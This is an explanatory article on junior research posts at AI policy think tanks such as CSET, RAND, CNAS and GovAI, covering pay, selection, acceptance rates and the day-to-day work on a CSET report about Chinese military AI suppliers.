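# Junior research jobs at AI policy think tanks as training for AI governance careers

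## What the jobs are, who offers them and on what terms

A think tank does research to inform or influence public policy. Washington alone has more than a hundred, and over the past decade some of them have taken up AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions, company practices and international arrangements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. *Research Scholar*, a 2026 job advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists research topics such as how a company should decide whether to release a new model, how strong the evidence is for the risks people attribute to AI, how AI will affect labour markets, and how states compete over it.

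Much of this research depends on junior people, whose titles include research assistant, research associate, research analyst and junior fellow. They work under a senior researcher for a few months to a few years. Most then move to government, an AI company or another think tank, so many people in the field regard the posts as training as well as employment. It is unclear how well the training works and how far its alumni would have got without it. The answers probably vary by post, because the posts differ so much in who pays, who picks the research topic and how long the money lasts.

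### Four organisations

Scholars of American think tanks usually sort them into three types. Research institutes resemble universities without students, and their researchers set the agenda and raise money from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. Contract researchers answer specific questions for paying government clients. Advocacy organisations depend on philanthropy and use research mainly to advance positions they already hold. The type matters to a junior researcher because it partly determines who chooses the research question. However, none of the four organisations that come up most often in AI governance careers fits its type very well.

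The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service and studies how AI, advanced computing, cyber operations and biotechnology affect security. It most resembles a research institute. Unlike most university centres, it writes mainly for policymakers. CSET hires current Georgetown master's students for single projects, one of which is a catalogue of more than 14,000 pieces of space debris.

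RAND, a large nonprofit, is the standard example of a contract researcher, but its AI work doesn't fit that model well. RAND says that much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which houses this work, is independently initiated and supported by donors. CAST grew out of two older RAND centres, the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) and the Meselson Center, in what RAND described as a merger in an advertisement on the job board Jobera. RAND was still recruiting under the TASP name in the summer of 2025 and had changed to CAST by April 2026, so "TASP" in an older CV or job listing refers to the AI policy side of what is now CAST.

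The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington nonprofit that works on defence and national security. Its 2026 posting, *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*, describes the centre as bipartisan and its research as fact-based. It also says the technology programme aims to help American and allied policymakers win and manage a competition with China. That puts CNAS somewhere between a research institute and an advocacy organisation, since it has no party line but its technology research is meant to serve a particular policy goal.

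GovAI began at Yale in 2016 and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and Washington, according to *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, its 2026 advertisement for someone to coach its fellows. Its research arm looks like a research institute, but its other arm, which trains more than 100 people a year through full-time fellowships, doesn't fit the usual types. GovAI runs these fellowships to produce trained people, whereas CNAS and CSET train junior researchers largely because they need help with their own projects.

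### What the titles mean

"Fellow" is the least informative of the titles because it covers both experienced researchers and newcomers. At CNAS a fellow is an experienced expert, and *Fellow / Senior Fellow, Technology and National Security Program* describes a three-year appointment for someone with a record in policy research. CSET pays its research fellows $100,000 to $120,000, well above what it pays analysts. At GovAI a Research Fellow is an experienced researcher on a two-year renewable contract, while a Summer Fellow may be new to the field and stays three months. RAND hosts Stanton fellows, who spend a year on nuclear security and may still be doctoral students.

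The other titles are not much more reliable as guides to the job. Research assistants at CNAS work full-time, while those on CSET's openings page in October 2026 were all Georgetown master's students. "Associate" has at least three meanings at RAND alone. RAND's *Educational Opportunities* describes summer associates, who are graduate students on short projects. *Technical AI Policy Associate*, a 2025 RAND posting, was open to people with a bachelor's degree. In RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), "Associate" is the lower of two grades and requires a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five. Few people could get this residency as a first job, although "resident" suggests a stage of training, as it is in medicine.

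Junior research jobs at AI policy think tanks can be sorted into three kinds by who pays the researcher, who directs the work and what the post is for.

Junior researchers in staff posts are employees of the think tank and usually support its own projects. The analyst job at CSET, the research assistant job at CNAS and the associate and resident jobs at RAND are all staff posts.

A training fellowship is a fixed-term position, usually lasting three to twelve months, whose stated purpose is the fellow's own development. GovAI's Seasonal Fellowships are the clearest example. In both London (*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*) and Washington (*DC Winter Fellowship 2027*), fellows explore the field for two weeks, choose a project with a supervisor's advice, and spend the remaining ten weeks carrying it out. GovAI's Research Scholar post is also a training fellowship, although it pays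 more than many staff researchers earn. GovAI designed the scholar's year to support a career in the field, and the scholar may spend it on research, advising policymakers or starting a new organisation.

In a placement fellowship, an outside body selects and pays a fellow to work at a host, such as an agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The main example in AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship in Washington. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's announcement of its 2027 round. From January to March, fellows take part-time remote training that they can combine with a job, ending with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach possible hosts, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. From about the summer they work full-time at the host, which supervises and directs them, while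 Horizon pays the salary. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks, as Congress and the agencies are reserved for more senior fellows. The think tank therefore gets a researcher without having to fund the salary, and the fellow may well do much the same work as a staff research assistant.

RAND's technology fellowship is harder to classify. It offers mentorship and research in the areas covered by RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, and is open to anyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. It lasts six months at first and up to three years with renewals. At six months it is recognisably a training fellowship, but by the third year it would be difficult to tell from a staff post. These details come from the listing *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a machine-written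 summary on an effective altruism job board, and need checking against RAND's own text.

### The terms on offer

Employers do not always state pay. CNAS gave no salary in its advertisements for AI research assistants. The closest figure is $55,000 to $65,000, from a job-board copy of *Research Assistant/Associate*, a June 2026 CNAS posting for the Indo-Pacific programme. Jobera (2026) shows the same range for a CNAS research assistant in transatlantic security, so it is a reasonable guess for the AI posts too. Horizon's $78,000 may be a yearly rate, although a junior term lasts only six months. Wildeford's mid-2025 survey of openings, *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, listed the previous round's salaries as yearly figures. If the new figure is also yearly, a single junior term pays about $39,000.

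| Post | Kind | Length | Entry requirement | Pay | Work authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET Research Analyst, 2026 | Staff post | No end date stated | Bachelor's degree and 2+ years' experience | $72,000–$80,000 | US work rights; no sponsorship |
| CNAS Research Assistant/Associate, technology programme, 2026 | Staff post | No end date stated; three years in a similar 2025 post | Bachelor's degree; 2+ years' experience for Associate | Not stated; $55,000–$65,000 in CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme | US work rights |
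| RAND Technical AI Policy Associate, 2025 | Staff post | One year, renewable for up to two more | Bachelor's degree | $47,100–$156,500 over four grades; lowest grade $47,100–$68,100 | Ability to get US security clearance preferred |
| RAND AI Policy Resident, 2026 | Staff post, not entry-level | Three years, renewable | Doctorate, or master's and 3 years, or bachelor's and 5 years | $110,900–$183,300 | Ability to get US security clearance preferred |
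| RAND technology fellowship, 2026 (*Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*) | Training fellowship, with long renewals | Six months, renewable up to three years | Undergraduate to mid-career | $40,000–$200,000 stipend in the US | Must be able to get US or UK clearance |
| GovAI Winter Fellowship, London, 2027 | Training fellowship | Three months | No degree requirement | £12,000, plus travel support | GovAI can sponsor a temporary visa |
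| GovAI Winter Fellowship, Washington, 2027 | Training fellowship | Three months | None; undergraduates welcome | $21,000, plus travel support | US work rights; no sponsorship |
| GovAI Research Scholar, 2026 | Training fellowship | One year, not renewable | No degree requirement | £75,000–£95,000 in London; $100,000–$150,000 in Washington | UK sponsorship; US only in exceptional cases |
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 (Binghamton University) | Placement fellowship | Six months, with a possible second term | Typically under 3 years' work and no doctorate | $78,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits | US work rights in the 2025 application round, per Wildeford |

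These are the advertised terms, and the actual pay and experience of the people hired may differ. For instance, GovAI does not require scholars to have a degree, but says the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience.

Pay depends partly on the type of think tank, and less on seniority than one might expect. General Washington think tanks pay their assistants poorly. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offered $55,000 to $60,000 for a research assistant in aerospace security in 2026. Organisations that work only on AI pay much more. At the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Wildeford works, the 2025 range for researchers started at $81,000 for people with as little as a year's experience. CSET falls in between. Someone with a bachelor's degree and two years of work experience could plausibly apply to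 CNAS, CSET and IAPS and find starting salaries more than $25,000 apart.

### How project money shapes the work

CNAS is the clearest example of how a grant affects a junior job. Its 2025 posting, which had the same title as its later one, offered a three-year appointment as lead research assistant on a three-year project about the risks of advanced AI. The assistant would support a fellow or senior fellow. Wildeford's survey lists that senior post, an associate fellow, a second research assistant for computing and semiconductor policy, and a project coordinator, all on three-year appointments for one initiative. The assistant's duties included interim and final grant reports, so a funder's timetable probably set the length of the jobs.

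As a result, someone else has chosen the topic before the junior researcher arrives. In 2026 CNAS sought a research assistant to work mainly on "AI sovereignty", the attempts of middle-sized powers to control their own AI supply, and to travel to low- and middle-income countries for it. An assistant who became more interested in, say, biological weapons would have to pursue that in their spare time or wait for another project. GovAI fellows have the opposite problem, because they choose their own topic but have twelve weeks to find one and finish the work.

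Funding also determines what happens when a job ends. A project assistant whose grant runs out needs a new grant or a new employer, however good the work was. Some posts have two-year terms, such as CNAS's *Research Assistant/Associate, Transatlantic Security Program*, where the assistant supports a programme director across a range of activities and so depends less on one piece of research. GovAI's scholars cannot renew, though they may compete for a Research Fellow post. RAND presented its one-year associate appointment as a way to create urgency in a fast-moving field. That may be true, but a one-year term also suits a centre that lives largely on donations and cannot be sure of next year's, though RAND does not give that as a reason.

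RAND's fellows could get some experience of both funding models, at least under the TASP name. The older listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, allowed them to spend up to one day a week on projects for RAND's clients and the rest of their time on the centre's own research areas.

An organisation with new money or new interest in its work can open posts before it has built the team around them. CSET made frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) a new research area in 2026. It closed applications for analysts on 6 July but was still looking for a team leader in October, so an analyst who joined early could have started before the team had one.

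### Who can afford to take them

Most of the Washington salaries are enough for a single person who shares a flat. National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Out of Reach* (2026) puts a fair rent for a two-bedroom flat in the District of Columbia at $2,246 a month, and counts rent as affordable when it takes no more than 30% of income. Two flatmates who split that rent need about $45,000 each, which every full-year salary in the table covers. On the coalition's figures, someone living alone in a one-bedroom flat would need to work 84 hours a week at the $18.40 minimum wage, or earn roughly $80,000 a year, which is the top of CSET's range for analysts.

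The lowest salaries leave little or nothing after basic living costs in Washington, DC. United For ALICE's *ALICE in District of Columbia* (2025) estimates that a bare survival budget for a single adult was $47,352 in 2023, excluding savings and student debt. RAND's lowest associate grade starts $252 below that, before adjusting for three years of inflation, and the CNAS range starts less than $8,000 above it. For two adults with an infant and a preschool child, the survival budget was $121,512, so a parent could take the CNAS or CSET job only with a second household income or money from elsewhere.

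London fellows face a similar calculation. Tuahene (2026), in *London surge causes largest rise in private rents this year*, reported from official statistics that the average private rent there reached £2,317 a month in July 2026. Three months at that rate would take about £6,950 of GovAI's £12,000, before tax. But the average includes family homes, and a room in a shared flat costs much less. Assuming a 37.5-hour week, the fellowship also pays close to double the London Living Wage of £14.80 an hour, which Cominetti and Murphy (2025), in *Calculating the Real Living Wage*, calculated from living costs. Research Scholars are well paid by the standards of London policy jobs. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute advertised a policy analyst post at £44,195 to £48,620, more than £26,000 below the bottom of the scholars' range.

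The harder financial problem with a three-month fellowship is covering the time before and after it. GovAI wants its fellows full-time and in person, and the 2027 winter round runs from 18 January to 9 April, in the middle of most university terms. A fellow with a job has to resign or negotiate leave, may be paying for a home elsewhere, and stops receiving fellowship pay after twelve weeks. People with savings, helpful parents or an employer who will hold their job open can manage this. Others probably never apply, and job postings can't show how many. In Washington, GovAI may offer part-time places at proportionate pay to people who already work in think tanks or government offices there, and it may adjust terms for candidates who couldn't afford to take part on the standard pay.

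Help with the costs of moving and waiting is uneven. CSET offers no relocation assistance, Horizon pays up to $3,000, and CNAS was offering some in 2025, according to Wildeford. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes it as suitable for, among others, final-year undergraduates who might need a few months of internship funding and mid-career people who need support during a transition of three to twelve months.

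Visa and citizenship rules may be a bigger obstacle than money for applicants from outside the United States. CSET will not sponsor a visa, and CNAS requires a legal right to work in the country. GovAI does not sponsor visas for its Washington fellows but can sponsor them for the research managers who coach those fellows. Wildeford described the 2025 openings at CNAS and RAND as open to non-Americans, though for CNAS this presumably meant foreigners who already had permission to work. RAND's fellowship admits only people who could obtain a security clearance, in practice American or British citizens and those who have lived in Britain for at least a year. Someone from India or Brazil with no such status has the best chance with GovAI in London, which can sponsor visas for both fellows and scholars there.

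## How applicants are chosen

In 2026 CSET asked applicants for its analyst jobs to submit a CV, a cover letter and a writing sample. It wanted people who could already do the job with limited supervision. GovAI's three-month fellowships are for people it will train, some of whom have little past work to show. Candidates go through a written application, two tests, an interview and reference checks.

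### The stages of a selection round

Most rounds begin with a CV and some short written answers. In 2025, Horizon asked for a CV of at most two pages and answers of up to 200 words on the applicant's motivation and experience, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). CSET asked for a cover letter explaining why the applicant wanted the job, which research area they preferred and what qualified them for the job. These answers help screen out people with no real interest in the work or none of the required background. They are less useful for telling good candidates apart, especially now that anyone can get a language model to write 200 competent words. In late 2024, GovAI's job advertisement *Talent Systems Specialist* already included dealing with a "proliferation of AI-assisted applications" among the job's duties.

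Human graders also add noise. *Hiring Retrospective* reviews the 2023 round of the ERA Fellowship, a related research programme with about 600 applicants. It recommends that one person mark every answer to the first question, another person every answer to the second, and so on. Every applicant then gets the same mix of strict and lenient graders, and a grader who liked one answer can't mark the applicant's next answer more generously because of it. However, marking can't start until the deadline has passed. Graders at Horizon don't know whose application materials they are reading. The number of applications also limits how closely anyone can read them. At five minutes each, 20,000 applications would take one person about 44 weeks of full-time work.

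For its winter 2027 rounds in London and Washington, GovAI gave the people it selected from the written applications an automated test of abstract reasoning, lasting about 20 minutes. The test is fairly new. Candidates for the *DC Fellowship 2025/26* went straight from the written submission to a work test and then an interview, but the *Winter Fellowship 2026* included the automated stage. GovAI doesn't give a reason for the change, though the likely one is a growing number of applicants. Someone still has to read every written application, but the test reduces the number of work tests that GovAI has to pay for and mark. It leaves out nearly everything specific to policy work, such as writing for an official or knowing what an agency has the legal power to do. It probably also favours people who have practised this kind of puzzle.

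CSET relied on the writing sample. Applicants chose which piece to submit, and it could be a class paper as long as it was at least two pages. A sample shows what someone can do with time to revise, which think tank researchers usually have. A short policy piece generally works better than a dissertation chapter, because the hiring manager wants to know whether the applicant can write for a busy official. But readers can't tell how much of a sample came from a professor's edits or a chatbot, and students whose courses never asked for policy writing start at a disadvantage.

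A work test, a short exercise modelled on the job, avoids some of these problems. Everyone does the same exercise, so an applicant with no publications can beat one with several. GovAI and Horizon both pay candidates for their time, which matters to people who would otherwise lose wages. Still, a short test can't show whether someone will keep going when a twelve-week project stalls in week six. GovAI also wants fellows who can judge which research directions are worth pursuing and which are feasible, and that is hard to assess when the organisation sets the question. GovAI's candidates do the test remotely, so they can get help from AI as easily as they could with a writing sample.

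Interviews usually come late because they take staff time. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy holds them in two stages, according to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Candidates who pass the first screening do a written task and a short pre-recorded interview, and only the finalists have a live one. A recording shows whether someone can speak clearly about AI policy, but an interviewer can't follow up on a vague answer. A live interviewer can ask candidates to defend what they wrote, which is also a decent check that they wrote it. But live interviews favor people who speak confidently and use the field's vocabulary easily, and those who already know others in the field have had more practice at both.

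References are the only stage that covers how a person works over months, including whether they finish things and how they take criticism. GovAI lists openness to feedback among its criteria, and a former manager knows more about that than an interviewer can find out in an hour. However, candidates normally pick referees who like them, and an undergraduate may have only professors to offer. At IAPS, after selection, a mentor has the final say on whether to work with a particular fellow.

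It is hard to know how well these selection methods predict good work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the organisation's first comprehensive database of what alumni did after the programme, which GovAI plans to use to refine its selection. Before that, GovAI presumably had only partial evidence about which kinds of applicants later did well. The database covers only people GovAI admitted, so GovAI can't use it to identify good candidates it rejected.

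### How hard it is to get in

GovAI's figures are not quite consistent. When it advertised for a research manager in Washington, GovAI reported nearly 20,000 applications and more than 100 participants a year, with an acceptance rate of 0.2%. But accepting 100 of 20,000 applicants would be a rate of 0.5%. If the 0.2% refers only to a Washington cohort of about 20 people, that cohort alone would have had 10,000 applications.

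The figures differ partly because GovAI gives a separate rate for each of its two cities. The 0.2% comes from the Washington advertisement, while GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* gives 0.5% for London, where each cohort has 40 to 50 people. The totals still don't add up, because at 0.5%, London's 80 to 100 places a year would account for 16,000 to 20,000 applications, leaving few or none for Washington. GovAI doesn't say which rounds it used to calculate the rates, so 0.5% is the safer figure for the programme as a whole. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* describes the challenge as finding the top 30 candidates in 15,000 applications without missing anyone good, which is also 0.2% but reads more like an illustration than a count.

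The growth has been very fast. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, according to GovAI's annual report. The report also puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 81, an increase of 125%, which implies 36 the year before. So the acceptance rate actually went up slightly, from about 0.37% to 0.45%, because places grew even faster than applications. (The director's introduction to the same report has 74 fellows, which would make it 0.41%.)

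Applicants' odds look much better at Horizon. In *Program Director (Talent)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported well over 1,000 applications to its latest fellowship round. In another advertisement from the same winter, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), Horizon said it was training and placing 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort so far. If both numbers refer to the same round, it took fewer than 3.5% of applicants. Outside the think tanks, Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*, which supports reporting and analysis on technology and democracy, drew over 800 applications for nine places. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027 but doesn't say how many people apply, and neither does CSET for its analyst jobs.

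| Programme | Applications | Places | Implied acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI fellowships, 2024 | 9,700 | 36 (calculated from the 2025 increase) | 0.37% |
| GovAI fellowships, 2025 | 18,000 | 81 (74 in the director's introduction) | 0.45% (0.41%) |
| GovAI fellowships, per year in 2026 advertisements | Nearly 20,000 | Around 100 | About 0.5% |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2026 | Well over 1,000 | 35 | Under 3.5% |
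| Tech Policy Press, 2025 | Over 800 | 9 | About 1.1% |
| IAPS fellowship, spring 2027 | Not stated | Up to 45 | Unknown |

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because they count applications and one person can send several. During the summer and early autumn of 2026, the same person could have applied to GovAI, Horizon and IAPS for programmes starting in January or February 2027. Suppose five programmes have 40 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all of them. Each programme accepts 4% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 200 of the 1,000 people, or 20%, get in.

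Applying also takes little effort. The first stage requires a CV and some writing, and GovAI encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification it lists. Many applicants were probably never serious contenders, and some who applied for places in Washington may not have had the right to work there. The share of people taking the work test who get a place would be a better measure of the competition, but GovAI doesn't publish it.

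Entry-level think tank jobs are scarce. Recent graduates of well-known universities sometimes apply for months without getting one, and the usual advice is to apply widely. At Horizon, applicants who narrowly miss a place on one programme may still have a chance at another, because staff look for people who would suit a different programme better than the one they chose.

### Choosing the able or the promising

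A training programme has to choose between applicants who are already good and those who would improve most. Suppose a fellowship would raise a Senate aide's chance of a career in AI policy from 90% to 95%, and a physics graduate's from 20% to 50%. Admitting the graduate adds 30 percentage points rather than five, but the aide is much more likely to end up working in AI policy. A programme that judges itself by where its alumni work will therefore tend to pick the aide, which is one reason to be careful with alumni figures.

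There are still good arguments for taking the aide. An official who learns about AI may be making decisions about it within months, so a small improvement could matter more than a large one in someone who is years from having any influence. Someone with long experience in one field can also be a beginner in another. A software engineer with ten years' experience may never have read a bill, and an Army officer may know exactly how the Pentagon buys equipment but little about how companies test AI models.

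GovAI and IAPS consider both potential and experience. GovAI looks for candidates who already have the strengths it wants or "show positive signs of being able to develop them". It says it aims for "a good proportion" of early-career people, but doesn't give a number. It says its cohorts have also included senior government officials, Senate staffers and, in London, a Nobel Peace Prize nominee. IAPS doesn't require policy experience or technical expertise. It looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, but counts policy or government experience as a strong plus.

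IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people with a wide range of experience. Ten are senior fellows, including a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army, and at least three are undergraduates. Two of the undergraduates already had research experience. One, in his second year at university, had done AI policy research on a joint project with the State Department, and the other had been a research fellow at an AI safety organisation. Several other fellows had already completed a fellowship elsewhere, including one at GovAI. In these programmes, "early-career" often means having a short but impressive record.

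Work tests and writing samples also favor people who are already skilled. Someone who would learn quickly but writes a mediocre first memo will probably be rejected at that stage. Organizations could look for potential by giving candidates comments on their test and asking for a second draft. That would take graders much longer, and GovAI, Horizon and IAPS don't mention doing it.

Think tanks filling staff posts have less of a dilemma, because they need the work done. CSET wanted analysts who could already use a statistical programming language and build a pivot table. An applicant without these skills, even one who could learn them in a month, would have to persuade CSET to wait or train elsewhere first.

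### Bringing your own funding

Some people join a think tank with their salary already covered. Programme directors often have more ideas than money to hire people, so they welcome a researcher who costs them little and may take one on without an open competition. Horizon's placement fellowships formalise this arrangement. According to a Rutgers listing for the 2027 round, the funding lasts one to two years, though junior fellows start with less. Horizon says it has placed all of its fellows so far, so the hard part for applicants is being selected by Horizon. Finding a host afterwards is more a question of fit.

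People can also ask a philanthropic funder for their own grant. They may need to budget for the host's overheads as well as their salary, and hosts typically want them for six to twelve months, since a newcomer spends the first two or three learning the job. Horizon's Career Accelerator offers career grants of up to $100,000, but by early 2026 it had committed about $400,000 across two cohorts with more than 60 people in total, an average of less than $7,000 each.

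Even with outside funding, someone at the think tank has to supervise the work, and for interns a manager's time or a spare desk is often harder to find than a salary. A newcomer who writes to think tanks without any prior contact also risks choosing a badly matched host or making a poor first impression, so it helps to ask someone who knows the organisation before writing.

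## What a junior researcher does, from research question to briefing

A policy research project usually starts with a decision facing someone in government and ends with a researcher explaining the findings to officials or journalists. *Think tank research*, an older guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a clear division of labour. Analysts collect data, read papers and news stories, and contribute to reports. Senior directors choose the direction of the research, settle its conclusions and present them to the outside world. But 80,000 Hours spoke to only three think tank employees for the guide, and junior researchers at CSET now do some of the work it assigns to directors.

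*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines which companies, universities and institutes sell AI to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian organisations into defence work. Cole McFaul, the first author, was a senior research analyst at CSET, Sam Bresnick was a research fellow and Daniel Chou was a data scientist. McFaul was close to the top of the junior ranks. He has a master's degree and had previously been a research analyst, according to Atlantic Council's *Cole McFaul*. The publications on his staff page, CSET's *Cole McFaul*, go back to March 2023, so the project better illustrates what a junior researcher can do after two or three years than in the first few months.

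The usual division of labour, pieced together from the CSET and CNAS job postings and the 80,000 Hours guide, looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Junior researcher | Senior researcher | Skill practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and proposal | Suggests questions, checks what others have published, helps draft the plan | Chooses between proposals and answers to the funder | Narrowing a topic to something an official has to decide |
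| Literature review | Finds and summarises research, government papers and news | Points out missing works and old disputes | Judging sources quickly |
| Data and interviews | Builds and checks the dataset, arranges interviews, takes notes | Approves the method, approaches the most senior interviewees | Data analysis, asking useful questions |
| Drafting | Writes sections or a full first draft | Settles the conclusions and recommendations | Writing for a reader with little time |
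| Review and publication | Corrects errors, answers comments, prepares charts | Decides which criticisms require a change | Accuracy, revising under criticism |
| Briefings and press | Prepares slides and summaries, sometimes presents | Meets the most senior officials | Explaining a finding in a few minutes |

### From a topic to a question

Some of CSET's research questions come from policymakers and other leaders who ask for help, and staff propose the rest, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*. Congressional offices will rarely bring a question to the newest analyst, but a junior analyst can propose one as a project after a few months on the job. CSET expects its analysts to follow developments in AI and national security policy, attend briefings around Washington and write summaries for colleagues, and through this work they learn which questions keep coming up without a good answer.

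The hard part is making the question narrow enough. "How is the Chinese army using AI?" is so broad that an analyst could read about it for a year. "Would sanctions on China's big state-owned defence companies cut the army off from AI?" is much closer to a decision American officials have to make, and the answer could be no. McFaul and his co-authors asked who the army's AI suppliers were, a question somewhere between the two. Their answer bears on which Chinese organisations should face sanctions, which exports need a licence and which research partnerships an American university should avoid.

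At CSET, analysts develop proposals with research fellows, data scientists and the centre's leaders, who decide which proposals go ahead. A proposal has to show that the evidence exists and that the team can get it. Access to evidence was probably the main attraction of the China project. Its authors noted that few people had studied the subject with data because so little was available, but they had thousands of the army's own contract notices.

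Managers also check for conflicts of interest when a project begins. CSET requires employees to disclose outside jobs, relationships and investments that might overlap with their work. Someone with a conflict may have to declare it in the report or leave the project.

The amount of practice junior researchers get at this stage varies between organisations. At CNAS, the topic usually comes with the grant, so assistants mainly influence the smaller questions within it. GovAI's fellows pick their own projects, according to its *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, so they get far more practice at choosing a question but less at persuading an organisation to fund one.

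### Reading and collecting the evidence

A literature review for a think tank covers academic papers, but also laws, budget documents, speeches, company statements and news reports, many of them written to persuade. CSET started a weekly meeting because its researchers had a growing backlog of technical AI papers. Volunteers now read one each and explain it to the others. They have also used the meetings for draft laws and government memos.

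For the China project, the researchers used existing literature to trace Beijing's attempts since 1978 to open up its defence industry. They also took the term "nontraditional vendor" from a report by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, but changed the definition to fit the information they could find. They counted a Chinese company as a nontraditional vendor if it did not report being state-owned.

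They then built the dataset in several steps:

1. They searched the army's contract notices for Chinese terms related to AI, such as those for "face recognition" and "swarm", from a list they had compiled by hand.
2. They classified each notice in two ways. One method compared the project title with longer lists of AI and non-AI terms. The other asked gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, whether the product met their definition of AI-related.
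3. If the two methods agreed, they accepted the result. If not, a person read the notice and decided.
4. They used the same model to extract the price, the winner and the other bidders from each notice, and checked some of the results by hand.
5. They looked up each of the 439 organisations that had won at least two contracts, recording when it was founded, where it was based, how much capital it had registered and who its parent organisation was.
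6. They credited the contracts of subsidiaries to their parents, which reduced the 439 organisations to 338.

The result was 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions.

Steps 3 and 5 are typical junior work. The paper thanks Seongeun Lee and Kristin Chang for research contributions without specifying what they did, and it may well have included some of this. Looking up 439 organisations is tedious, but it is the best way for a researcher to learn how far to trust the headline finding. Many Chinese companies hide or complicate their ownership, and the paper counts a company with undisclosed ties to the state as a "nontraditional" vendor. It acknowledges that many of the vendors almost certainly have such ties.

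The language model reduced the sorting people had to do, but they still had to decide what to count. The definition includes data collection and hardware that may enable AI, and "cloud platform" is on the list of terms that mark a project as AI-related. A stricter definition would have produced a smaller dataset. The two classification methods can also make the same mistake, for instance when a seller puts a fashionable word in the title of an ordinary project, and nobody would then have read the notice. The authors call the model's work accurate, but their description of the method doesn't include an error rate or the number of notices they checked.

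Other projects depend more on talking to people. CNAS expects its research assistants to organise workshops and dinners and to conduct interviews abroad. For another CNAS report, a researcher consulted dozens of experts from government, industry and civil society through interviews and a roundtable at the centre. Officials can explain how a rule works in practice, which public documents rarely do, but they may also want to defend their agency's record. The junior researcher usually finds people to contact, writes the invitations, prepares questions and takes notes. It helps to have a well-known senior colleague's name on the invitation.

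### Drafting and review

A think tank report has to be useful both to an official who may read only the first page and to a specialist who will go straight to the methods. The China report has a two-page executive summary, more than 30 pages of main text and several appendices. CSET also released the summary separately, as *Executive Summary from “Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion”*. Cutting a year's work to two pages is good practice for writing a policy memo, a short document advising a particular decision-maker on what to decide and why.

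The kind of recommendation a draft should make depends on the organisation. CSET says it doesn't advocate for policies, although its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. The China report accordingly advises the United States to develop a "sophisticated, evidence-based approach" to protecting research and the economy. That advice is hard to disagree with, but it gives an official little to act on.

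CNAS wants its assistants to write recommendations that someone can act on. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), on how the US government should prepare for risks from advanced AI, names the bodies that should act. It recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and that the White House science office and the National Security Council lead a joint working group that reports regularly to Congress. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's centre for testing AI models, become the lead agency on AI risks, with enough money for the job. To write like this, a junior author has to learn which office has the legal power to do what. Naming an agency also makes a recommendation easier to attack, because a reader can object that the agency is too small or has other priorities.

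Drafts go to colleagues first and then, for some reports, to outside experts. McFaul and his co-authors thank seven people for feedback and assistance, as well as three reviewers, one of them anonymous and another Tai Ming Cheung, whose book on Chinese technology and security they cite. They also had a translator, a fact-checker, an editor and a designer. Reviewers help most when they know the subject well enough to object to particular sentences, and a draft read by only one or two polite people is usually noticeably worse. The junior author goes through the comments, fixes what is wrong and works out a reply to the rest.

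Even so, small mistakes got through. The paper counts 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, and calls this a 16% increase when it is 20%. The error may come from dividing the difference by the later number instead of the earlier one. The paper also describes May to December as seven months, when it is eight. The main text gives 1,560 as the number of organisations that won at least one contract, while an appendix gives 1,747, perhaps because only the first number treats subsidiaries as part of their parents. None of this affects the main findings, but a company trying to stay off a sanctions list could use an arithmetic error to challenge the evidence. A junior researcher is often the last person with the patience to recalculate every percentage.

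### Briefings and press

CSET gave the story to the Wall Street Journal as an exclusive. The newspaper quoted McFaul, the analyst, on the data and the range of technologies the Chinese army wanted, and Bresnick, the fellow, on the choices facing Washington, such as wider sanctions or limited cooperation (CSET, *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*). Trade publications followed, including Inside AI Policy on 5 September (CSET, *New players in China’s AI sector spur concern over ‘military-civilian fusion’*, 2025). A month later, McFaul and Bresnick published their own article in Foreign Policy (CSET, *Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Military*, 2025).

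This is well beyond what the 80,000 Hours guide would lead an analyst to expect, but others at CSET did it too. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* credits two research analysts and a senior research analyst with an article in The Hill against a ban on state AI laws. Others presented at academic conferences or helped organise a workshop. An annual report features successes, so it can't show how often a typical analyst gets such chances. The job posting describes the more modest role of developing presentations for policymakers and "helping to deliver" them.

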